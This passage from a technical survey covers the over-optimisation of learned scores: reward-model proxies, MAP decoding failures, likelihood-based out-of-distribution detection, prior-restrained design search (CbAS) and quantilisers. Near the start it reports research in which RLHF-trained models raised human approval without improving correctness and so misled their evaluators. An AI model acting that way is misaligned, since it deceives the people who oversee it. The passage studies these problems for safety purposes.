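Most of the scores treated as ground truth in these experiments come from other learned models. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want, and that reward models tend to be correlated with each other. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, a policy that exploits it scores well on both, and the measured decline is smaller than the real one.

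The stories in Raychev and colleagues' experiments show how much can depend on the gold model. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters, learned from votes on Reddit stories, and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some of which gave only a verdict while others reasoned first. At every size, the reasoning judges matched the gold model more often on a fixed test set. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. A single judge could also become a worse source of reward as its accuracy improved. One version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

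Part of the explanation may be that accuracy only measures how well a reward model ranks outputs, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

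The gold model's scores may also have been biased towards judges like itself, since it too gives only a verdict. In one setting, 94% of the stories the verdict-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line, and few people would enjoy reading many of them. When Raychev and colleagues had a different learned judge compare the two kinds of policy, it preferred the verdict-only policy in 42 of 80 pairs, which is too close to half to settle the question.

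Human judges are not a perfect standard either. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares answers from before and after training with learned rewards. Human approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on question answering and by 14 on programming, so a curve that used it as the gold score would have gone up, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate in judging answers rose from 43% to 58% in one question-answering set-up, and from 31% to 46% on programming.

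Many papers use very few human evaluators to check their results. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used two experts in a blind comparison, and their verdicts were in the same direction as the automated ones. The human study in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on image generators, covered 30 prompts and had a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors.

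Choi and colleagues used far more human ratings, from existing collections in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, rather than training a policy, and calculated how much the average human rating rose. Their formula, with A and B estimated from 30% of the items, predicted the gain on the rest well. For summaries, at a KL divergence of 0.10, the average gain was 0.215 rating points and the formula's typical error was 0.017, compared with 0.031 for a formula without the B term.

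This supports the shape of the curve near its start, with people as the judges, but it doesn't cover the peak. Choi and colleagues checked their predictions mainly up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2, the mildest selection, normally uses 0.19. Human raters did see quality fall in Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries, but the formulas for that fall were fitted to learned judges' scores.

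## Learned likelihoods, and the use of a prior to restrain them

Learned likelihoods fail under strong optimisation much as reward models do. This happens when a translation program searches for the most probable translation of a sentence, and when a protein designer searches for the sequence most likely to fluoresce. But the likelihood from a model of ordinary inputs can also keep a search away from inputs where another model's predictions are wrong.

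### The most probable translation is often empty

A neural translation model gives every possible translation of a sentence a probability, but there are far too many to check, so most systems use beam search. It builds translations one token at a time and keeps only the k most probable partial translations after each step, where k is the beam width. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, explains why bad translations often have causes other than this crude search missing the best ones.

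Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find the most probable translation under the model. Their program starts from the translation that beam search found and explores the alternatives one branch at a time. It abandons a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1 and can only lower it. The best complete translation at the end of the search is therefore certain to be the most probable one.

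They ran this search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English-German model. The table shows the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

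For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words. Beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find these empty translations. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 made the search take ten times as long, and it still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences, but BLEU fell because the translations became too short.

Other networks had the same fault. An older recurrent design gave empty translations for 47.7% of sentences, and a larger, highly tuned model did so for 25.8%. The fault was most common in long sentences, and the standard model's most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences with more than 40 tokens.

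A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so an empty translation has only one factor, the probability of stopping immediately. Suppose that is one in 10,000, and that a good translation has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The good translation has a probability of 0.7³⁰, or about one in 44,000. The empty translation is over four times as probable, although it would appear only about once in 10,000 samples from the model.

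Stahlberg and Byrne tried two corrections to the score. When they required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring translations were still less than half as long as the source. Dividing the log-probability by the length gave translations of about the right length, but on a subset of the sentences exact search then scored 36.4, below the 37.0 of plain beam search. They concluded that such corrections do not fix the underlying fault.

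### A perfect model can have a bad peak

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that the most probable output can be bad even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples are junk, spread evenly over 10 bad outputs, and the rest are spread evenly over K good ones. A perfect model gives each bad output a probability of ε/10 and each good output (1 − ε)/K. The bad outputs are therefore the most probable if

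ε > 10 / (K + 10).

For a simple sentence with 20 good translations, a third of the training data would have to be junk before the most probable output was junk. But if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, a junk rate of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one training example in a trillion were junk, a perfect model's most probable abstract would be junk, even though only one in a trillion of its samples would be.

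Other kinds of noise harm sampling instead. Suppose the training data consists of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The most probable story still has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

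Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches for the most probable answer to each of 1,000 instructions under versions of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. Under the original model, the most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of prompts, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca's most probable answer to another 46 prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

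These results fit the argument about junk. When the original model's most probable answer was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a single fact, so one good answer could take most of the probability. An open-ended prompt has many good answers, each with only a tiny share of the probability, so an empty answer can be more probable than any of them.

But the fault may be easier to avoid than Stahlberg and Byrne suggested. Yoshida and colleagues searched a translation model for the most probable output of exactly a given length, up to 12 tokens. Once the length allowed a complete sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant. Fixing the exact length removes the advantage that shorter translations still have when only a minimum length is set. Stahlberg and Byrne had also found that exact search restricted to the correct length scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search.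 A likelihood can therefore be a good score for comparing similar outputs even if it is a poor one for choosing among all possible outputs.

### Probability and correctness in newer language models

Exact search is too slow for the long answers that current language models write, so recent studies use other methods to obtain more probable answers. One method replaces the model's distribution p with the power distribution, which is proportional to p^α. At α = 1 this is the original distribution, and as α grows it concentrates on the most probable answers.

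In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to match this distribution at α = 4. Without instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-7B ended up giving answers that were far too short, much like the translation models under exact search. The instruction-tuned version did not have this problem, and its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 73.1% to 78.4%.

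Even on the untuned model, a sampler that only roughly approximates the power distribution raised accuracy on the same problems from 39.0% to 70.6%. Talwar and colleagues found that such samplers avoid very short answers because they never converge to their target distribution. As with beam search, incomplete optimisation improved the results.

A short formula shows when concentrating on probable answers helps. Let f be any property of an answer, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Raising α slightly gives more weight to answers whose log-probability is above average, so the average of f changes at the rate

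dE[f]/dα = Cov(f, log p).

Accuracy on a question therefore rises only if its correct answers tend to be more probable than its wrong ones. By the same formula, answers get shorter if short ones tend to be more probable.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured how an answer's probability relates to its correctness on six benchmarks, using models from the Qwen and Olmo families. Across different questions, more probable answers tended to be correct more often, especially in mathematics. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation averaged about zero on every benchmark except the mathematics one. A high probability therefore mostly indicates an easy question, which is little help to a search that has to choose between answers to the same question.

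They also varied the settings of eight methods for generating text. Most changes that raised the probability of the answers did not reliably make them more accurate. Probability was more informative on questions that a model usually got right, where a search can improve the answers least.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested beam search over whole steps of reasoning. The widest search generated 16 candidates at each step and kept four. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored the steps by their own confidence. One model's accuracy hardly changed, and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. The larger loss was about one and a half standard errors, so the evidence of harm is weak, but the extra search brought no gain. With a separately trained step grader, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

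Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to the optimiser's curse and calculate a maximum useful number of candidates. However, they assume that the errors are independent of quality, and with such errors, selection can't do worse on average than choosing at random. If the losses are real, the models must have scored some kinds of wrong step higher than right ones.

Beam search is still common in translation. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beam widths of 3 to 5 usually improve results and much larger ones harm them, and that there is evidence that beam search is also the best method for translation with recent language models. This is consistent with Yoshida and colleagues' argument, since a sentence has far fewer good translations than an open-ended request has good answers.

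### Typical sets

The most probable output can be very unusual even when the data contains no junk. Suppose someone flips a coin a thousand times, with a 60% chance of heads on each flip. The most probable sequence is a thousand heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times likelier than any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 600 heads that almost every sequence the flips produce is one of them.

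Information theorists call these ordinary outputs the typical set, meaning the outputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy. Long sequences sampled from p almost always belong to this set, but the most probable sequence often does not. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, lists this as one explanation for why searching for the most probable text gives poor results.

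For example, when n is large, samples from the standard normal distribution in n dimensions mostly lie far from its point of highest density. The density at distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it peaks at the origin. But r² is the sum of n squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean n and standard deviation √(2n). For any large n, r is therefore about √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

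A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. In a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 55 from the origin. The density is 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher at half that distance, but a ball of half the radius has 10⁹²⁵ times less volume, so fewer than one sample in 10⁴⁰⁰ falls inside it. Sampling succeeds where maximising fails because the chance of sampling from a region depends on both its density and its volume, whereas a maximiser uses only the density.

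*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a normal distribution centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it. The paper also describes a network trained on pictures of clothing. Of all the images its developers tested, the network assigned the highest density to a completely black one, but it never generated a black image.

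### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

A learned density might be used to detect when a search has moved away from the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, an image generator that can calculate the density of any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers.

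The house numbers got higher densities than CIFAR-10's own test images. Density is usually measured in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

The result also held for other models and datasets. Two other kinds of generator, the PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, gave house numbers higher likelihoods too. A Glow model trained on clothing favoured handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits against 2.958 for clothing (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10.

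Part of the explanation is that some image collections vary less than others. If the model is a standard normal distribution, and the unfamiliar data has the same centre but half the standard deviation, the unfamiliar images lie about half as far from the peak as ordinary samples. In 3,072 dimensions, their average log-density is then 1,152 nats higher. For a simplified version of Glow, the 2018 paper shows that differences in the data's averages and variances can explain the gap.

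A search can also exploit a reference density, because the density is itself a learned score. If a designer rejects every candidate whose density is below some threshold, the black image and the house numbers still pass. If the designer instead adds the log-density to the objective, the added term rewards moves towards blank or repetitive outputs. Drawing candidates from the reference avoids this, because the black image almost never comes up.

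A stricter filter would accept only candidates with a typical density, neither too low nor too high. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues built a test like this for single inputs or batches. It caught several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between models. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) says that nobody had yet made the idea work for single inputs in general. *SCOPED* (2025) adapts it to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

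An optimiser could exploit this filter too. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) notes that a point at the right distance from the origin is not necessarily typical. In 3,072 dimensions, a point with one coordinate of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else has the same density as an ordinary sample. Even a coordinate above 6 is very rare in real samples, but a search that only had to keep the density constant could reach this point.

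### Conditioning a prior on success

In engineering problems, the score is often a prediction of whether a design has a desired property. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) introduced CbAS, a method for using such a predictor without trusting it everywhere.

It needs two learned models. The predictor gives P(S|x), the probability that design x achieves the goal S, such as fluorescing above some level. The prior p(x) is a generator fitted to the designs in the predictor's training data, so it is high where the predictor has had examples to learn from. (A designer could instead fit the prior to realistic designs, such as proteins known to fold.) Bayes' rule combines them:

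p(x|S) = P(S|x) · p(x) / P(S).

CbAS aims to sample from the distribution of ordinary designs, given that they succeed, instead of finding the design x with the highest probability of success, P(S|x). The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty has the same form as this distribution, with an exponential of the reward in place of P(S|x).

The formula limits how far the predictor can move the search away from the prior. Since P(S|x) is at most 1, no design becomes more than 1/P(S) times as probable as it was under the prior, where P(S) is the average predicted success rate for samples from the prior. If P(S) is one in 1,000 and the predictor's bad errors cover a millionth of the prior, those errors make up at most 0.1% of the results. A more ambitious goal lowers P(S), which weakens the limit. If P(S) is one in a million, the same errors could make up all of the results.

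An overconfident predictor can also easily outweigh the prior. Suppose the predictor gives every design a normally distributed estimate with the same standard deviation. An exotic design with a mean estimate exactly at the target has a 50% predicted chance of success, while a familiar design five standard deviations below has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. The combined score favours the exotic design unless the prior makes it at least 1.7 million times less probable than the familiar one. If the standard deviation were twice as large, a factor of about 80 would be enough to reverse this.

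Sampling from p(x|S) directly is impractical, because successes are so rare that almost every sample from the prior would be useless. CbAS approaches it in stages, using a second generator q, the search model, which starts as a copy of the prior:

1. Draw a batch of designs from the search model.
2. Score them with the predictor, and set a temporary target at a chosen percentile of the scores. The target can rise from one round to the next but not fall.
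3. Give each design a weight of (p(x)/q(x)) · P(S′|x), where S′ means reaching the temporary target.
4. Refit the search model to the weighted designs, and repeat.

The weights are chosen to bring the new search model as close as possible to p(x|S), measured by KL divergence. This means maximising the average log-probability that the new model assigns to samples from p(x|S). Those samples are not available, but the average can be estimated from designs drawn from the current search model, q(x), with each design weighted by (p(x)/q(x))·P(S|x). The ratio p(x)/q(x) corrects for the search model's growing shift towards high-scoring designs. Without it, each round would add to the selection made in the last, and the influence of the prior would fade.

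Brookes and colleagues first tested CbAS on a one-dimensional problem whose true objective has two peaks. They trained one predictor on noisy data from only half of the range. Its predictions kept rising in a region where the true objective drops to zero, so maximising them would have led to a worthless design. After 50 rounds of 100 samples, CbAS had settled near a real peak. It also worked with a second predictor trained on data from the whole range, so the prior did not restrict the search too much in this case.

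The main experiment concerned green fluorescent protein, which biologists use to make parts of cells visible. The team started from a dataset of about 50,000 variants with measured brightness and kept the 34,256 in the brighter group. They fitted a statistical model to these and treated its predictions as the true brightness, because they had no measurements for new designs. Then they trained the predictors and the prior on 5,000 variants from the dimmest fifth, so that the search had to go beyond the training data to succeed.

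All the predictors, including those that averaged 5 or 20 networks, were badly biased on brighter variants. The team compared CbAS with seven other methods, allowing each 10,000 sequences or search steps per run. The three methods with no prior found designs with high predicted brightness but low true brightness. CbAS reached the highest true brightness, and those of its designs predicted to be brighter tended to be truly brighter.

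One of the three, DbAS, uses the same loop without the ratio p(x)/q(x), so the difference between its results and those of CbAS is good evidence that the prior helped. But each result is an average of only three runs, and the prior may have faults. Brookes and colleagues knew that image models can give unfamiliar data high likelihoods, and reported that they had not seen this with proteins. Their search model starts from the prior's own samples and moves gradually, so it is probably less likely to reach such faults than a direct search for high density.

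### Refitting the predictor as the search moves

CbAS keeps the predictor fixed while the search moves away from the data that trained it. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, showed that refitting the predictor in each round can help even without new measurements. They keep the same training examples but give each one a weight of

w = q(x) / p₀(x),

where q is the current search model and p₀ is the distribution of the training data. Examples similar to the designs now under consideration count for more, so the predictor uses its limited flexibility where the search needs it.

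The theory bounds the oracle gap, which is the average difference between the predicted and true probabilities of success for designs from the search model. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference for any one design is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the true distribution of outcomes and the predicted one. If this divergence averages ε over the search model's designs, the oracle gap is at most √(ε/2). Refitting with the weights above is intended to minimise ε. A small gap would mean the predicted success rate is reliable, but Fannjiang and Listgarten acknowledge they do not know how to measure the gap in practice.

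Refitting also leaves the predictor with less data to learn from. A common measure of the effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw². If one of a thousand examples has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, together they count as only about 110 examples. Fannjiang and Listgarten reduced this problem by raising each weight to the power 0.2, which turns a weight of a million into about 16, but no weighting can help in a region with no examples.

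They also tested the method on designing superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. The goal was to find the highest critical temperature. As in the protein experiment, a model fitted to the full dataset, here 21,263 materials, stood in for the truth. The predictor's training data imitated the 80% of materials with the lowest critical temperatures. The table shows the median true temperature of the designs the predictor ranked highest and the typical size of its errors, averaged over ten trials.

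| Search method | Median, fixed predictor | Median, refitted predictor | Error, fixed | Error, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 K | 76.4 K | 17.2 K | 12.9 K |
| DbAS (no prior) | 57.0 K | 78.9 K | 29.6 K | 24.5 K |
| Reward-weighted regression (no prior) | 43.4 K | 71.4 K | 7.4 K | 12.7 K |
| Cross-entropy method (no prior) | 34.5 K | 67.0 K | 148.3 K | 29.4 K |

Refitting raised the median for every method. For CbAS, it also raised the share of top designs that beat the best material in the training data, from 0.11% to 3.78%. Only 0.006% of random draws from the training distribution beat that material.

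On this task, the prior in CbAS made predictions more accurate than those of DbAS but did not clearly improve the designs. This is weaker support for the prior than the protein experiment gave. DbAS had a slightly higher median both with and without refitting, but CbAS found better single designs, with an average maximum of 119.8 K after refitting, compared with 111.6 K for DbAS.

The most accurate predictor was also not the most useful. Reward-weighted regression had the smallest errors with a fixed predictor, and refitting made its errors larger but raised the median by 28 K. A cautious search can have an accurate predictor just because it stays near the designs the predictor was trained on. Fannjiang and Listgarten recommend combining refitting with a method like CbAS, because staying closer to the data also keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

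### Lowering the predictions that a search would exploit

Conservative objective models, which Brandon Trabucco and co-authors introduced in 2021, restrain the search without a separate model of ordinary designs. During training, a short search starts from known designs and follows the predictor f uphill. Training then minimises

The model f is trained to minimise this loss:

½ · average of (f(x) − y)² on the data + α · (average f on the search's designs − average f on the data).

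The first term fits f to the data. The second, weighted by α, penalises f for predicting higher values on the search's designs than on the data.

The first part fits the measurements y. The second part lowers the predictions for designs that the search found, and raises those for known designs so that training doesn't simply lower every prediction. A designer then runs a similar search on the finished predictor.

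The method uses no density, so it avoids the problem of a density that is high in the wrong places. But the penalty applies to every design the training search reaches, including designs that really are better than those in the data, so a large α can hide real improvements. A small α may leave some errors uncorrected, and a longer or different search may reach errors the training search never found.

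### Tests in the laboratory

The protein and superconductor experiments both used a fitted model in place of the truth. Like the experiments with gold reward models, they can therefore miss errors that this model shares with the predictor. Both experiments used different types of model for the two roles, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Surojit Biswas and colleagues used a simpler restraint, a hard limit on how far a designed protein could be from a known one. They trained predictors on as few as 24 measured variants, and when they tested their best designs in the laboratory, these were about as active as proteins from much larger screening projects. A fixed limit involves no learned density whose errors an optimiser could exploit, but it treats all designs within the limit as equally trustworthy, even though a single mutation can stop a protein from working.

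## Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A search can also stay close to a trusted source by picking at random among the source's better candidates instead of taking the best one. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed an agent that does this, which she called a quantiliser. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would pursue that goal whether or not it caused a crash. A quantiliser would choose from the more profitable things that a human trader might do, and human traders rarely crash the market.

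### The algorithm and its guarantee

A quantiliser needs a reference distribution, a proxy score and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then works in three steps:

1. Rank the possible outputs by proxy score.
2. Start from the highest score and add up the outputs' reference probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. Draw one output at random from this top fraction, in proportion to the reference probabilities.

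The outputs in the top fraction have a total reference probability of q, so the quantiliser divides each of their probabilities by q so that they sum to 1. If an output straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability inside the top fraction counts. Outputs below the cut-off get a probability of zero. With q = 1, the quantiliser samples from the reference distribution unchanged, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only outputs the reference might produce.

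The fraction q is a share of the probability, not of the number of options. A clever AI therefore could not make a dangerous plan more likely by listing thousands of trivial variants of it, a possibility raised by a reader of the blog post *Explained simply quantilizers*. All the variants together have only the probability that the reference distribution gives them.

Write Q(y) for the quantiliser's probability of output y. The algorithm ensures that

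Q(y) ≤ ref(y) / q for every y.

Now let c(y) be the harm that output y does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

Σ Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ref(y)·c(y).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm of the reference distribution. If human traders crash the market once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that uses their decisions as its reference does so at most once in 100,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which outputs cause it, but the proof assumes that an output does the same harm whoever produces it.

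In the limit, the protein design method CbAS samples from the reference distribution of ordinary designs, conditioned on success. If success means scoring above a fixed cut-off, this is quantilising with q equal to the fraction of reference designs that succeed.

Taylor also proved that a quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score of any policy whose expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's for every possible harm function. All the harm might come from a single output, so such a policy can't give any output y a probability above ref(y)/q. A quantiliser maximises the expected proxy score within these limits by giving outputs their maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities add up to 1.

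The optimality result applies to a designer who knows only that the harm is never negative and is rare under the reference. A designer who knows more may do better. For example, if the worst errors cluster at the very highest scores, sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles would avoid them. This has the same worst-case limit as sampling from the top tenth, but gives a lower proxy score.

### A worked example

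Suppose the reference distribution produces one output that is useless but harmless, one that is useful, and one that is disastrous but gets a very high score from the proxy.

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Disaster | 0.0001 | 10 | −100 |

A maximiser always picks the disaster. For a quantiliser with q = 0.1, the top fraction consists of the disaster and the useful output, whose probabilities add up to 0.1. Dividing each by 0.1 gives the useful output a probability of 0.999 and the disaster 0.001, which is ten times the disaster's probability under the reference.

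The next table compares several policies, including best-of-n.

| Policy | Chance of disaster | Chance of useful output | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 1.09 | −0.01 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.001 | 10% | 90% | 1.90 | −9.1 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.1% | 65% | 0.66 | 0.55 |
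| Best-of-100 | 1.0% | 99% | 1.09 | −0.01 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 1.86 | −8.6 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% | 10 | −100 |

The quantiliser with q = 0.1 is ten times as good as the reference, but reducing q further makes the results worse while the proxy score keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, describes this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

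### Best-of-n has a similar limit

As derived earlier, best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as the reference does, so its expected harm is at most n times the reference's. The same limit applies to any rule for picking one of n draws, since the chance that output y is among them is at most n·ref(y). One such rule is soft best-of-n, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses. It picks one of the draws at random, with weights that grow exponentially with score.

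Training a model's weights does not provide this protection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that training can make a behaviour common even if it was at first too unlikely for anyone to find by sampling.

Beirami and colleagues give the exact probabilities for best-of-n. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

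Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ.

For the useless output in the example, F is 0.9 and F⁻ is zero, so best-of-10 returns it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. That is why best-of-10 does worse than the quantiliser with q = 0.1, although both have the same tenfold limit on harm. The quantiliser multiplies the probability of every output in its top fraction by 1/q, whereas best-of-n reaches a factor of n only at the very top of the ranking. Best-of-n also sometimes returns a mediocre output because all its draws were poor.

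When no single output has much probability, a quantiliser's output beats a random draw from the reference on the proxy with probability 1 − q/2, compared with n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. If neither method can make any output more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference, these probabilities are 95% and 91%. Best-of-n would need 19 draws to reach 95%, which nearly doubles its limit on harm. But best-of-19 has a KL divergence from the reference of only 2.0 nats, compared with 2.3 for the quantiliser. Best-of-n is therefore more efficient when the designer wants to limit the average log ratio, and the quantiliser is more efficient for limiting the largest ratio.

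The two methods also respond differently to more samples. Drawing more samples makes best-of-n optimise more strongly, whether or not the designer wants that. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) separates the number of draws N from the limit M. Its method draws N outputs, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. With 1,000 draws and M = 10, it picks from the 100 highest-scoring outputs. With M fixed, drawing more samples only makes the cut-off more accurate.

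They found this rule by looking for the policy that maximises the proxy score minus a penalty on any probability above M times the reference's. The solution is a quantiliser with q = 1/M, though they do not cite Taylor's work. The guarantee also holds exactly with a finite number of draws. Each of the N draws produces y with probability ref(y), and the method then returns that draw with probability at most M/N. Summed over all N draws, the probability of returning y is at most M·ref(y).

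Sriraman and Block also bound how far this method falls short of a good comparison policy, and the bound does not get worse as N grows. The designer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the most common method where nobody needs this guarantee.

Sampling like this is easy to set up for a language model. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes another way, which is to estimate the cut-off score from a batch of samples and then draw until an output exceeds it. This takes an average of 1/q draws per answer. Training a model to do the same in one draw is harder. In a discussion of an article on risk-averse AIs from the research organisation Forethought, a co-author of the article called how to train a quantiliser an open problem. A network trained to imitate a quantiliser's outputs might mistakenly make some rare output thousands of times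 as likely, and the theorem would not cover that case.

### When quantilising beats copying or maximising

The guarantee limits harm, but a designer also wants good results. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilising is the best choice overall. Carey splits the true objective into the proxy U and a hidden part, I, that the designer left out. The reference distribution consists of human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that their average value of I is at least −k, because teachers who forget to mention something important will still mostly respect it in what they do.

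If the hidden part can only lower the true value, never raise it, the earlier guarantee gives

average true value ≥ (average proxy score of the quantiliser) − k/q.

In the three-output example, the hidden part of the disaster is −110 and its probability is 0.0001, so k = 0.011. With q = 0.1, the formula gives 1.009 − 0.11, or about 0.90. This result equals the quantiliser's true value because all the hidden loss lies in its top fraction.

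The best q depends on how much a lower q raises the proxy score. Suppose the scores under the reference follow a standard normal distribution. Sampling from about the top 3% then gives the best guarantee if k is 0.01, and sampling from about the top 18% does if k is 0.1. If all outputs have nearly the same proxy score, the designer should copy the reference, because selecting among them gains little.

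Carey then relaxes the assumption about the hidden part. If the hidden part can be very good but never worse than some fixed loss, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or copying the demonstrations, and quantilising is never better than both. If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the demonstrations gives any guarantee.

For example, suppose one action in a hundred has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another has a hidden harm of 1,000, so they cancel out in the demonstrations. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 might drop the first action and keep the second. It would then choose the harmful action 10% of the time, for an average loss of 100. Larger benefits and harms would increase this loss but leave the demonstrations' average at zero. MIRI also reported that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

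Other ways of mixing imitation with optimisation do not necessarily give the same protection. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 blog post by Carey, considers agents that add a bonus for likely actions to the proxy score and take the action with the highest total. Such an agent usually settles on one action. When actions are continuous, each one has almost no probability under the reference distribution, so the chosen action could do unlimited hidden harm. The guarantee therefore depends on choosing at random within the top fraction.

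Carey's experiments used three simple games with flawed proxies:

- In Mountain Car, the true goal is to drive out of a valley quickly, and the proxy is how far right the car is. The maximiser parked on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, the true goal is for a one-legged robot to stay up and move forward, and the proxy is how far it leans forward. The maximiser leaned over and fell.
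- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the designer dislikes a trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser used the trick.

The quantilisers got higher true scores than the maximisers in all three games. But only one, the Hopper quantiliser with q = 0.01, did much better than copying all the human demonstrations. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying. The abstract's claim that quantilising "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

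The results also did not match the theory. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part there is purely a penalty, yet quantilising worked best in Hopper. One likely reason is a lack of data. Carey's quantilisers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games. In pinball, lowering q didn't even clearly raise the proxy score, so these networks were probably poor approximations of real quantilisers. The experiments show that imitating good demonstrations is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but they are a weak test of Taylor's theorem.

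### Finding a reference that is safe enough

If the reference does harm 1% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could do harm every time without breaking its guarantee, so the guarantee is useless in this case. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten one. It then asks where designers would get distributions they can trust, and how they would estimate the harm in them.

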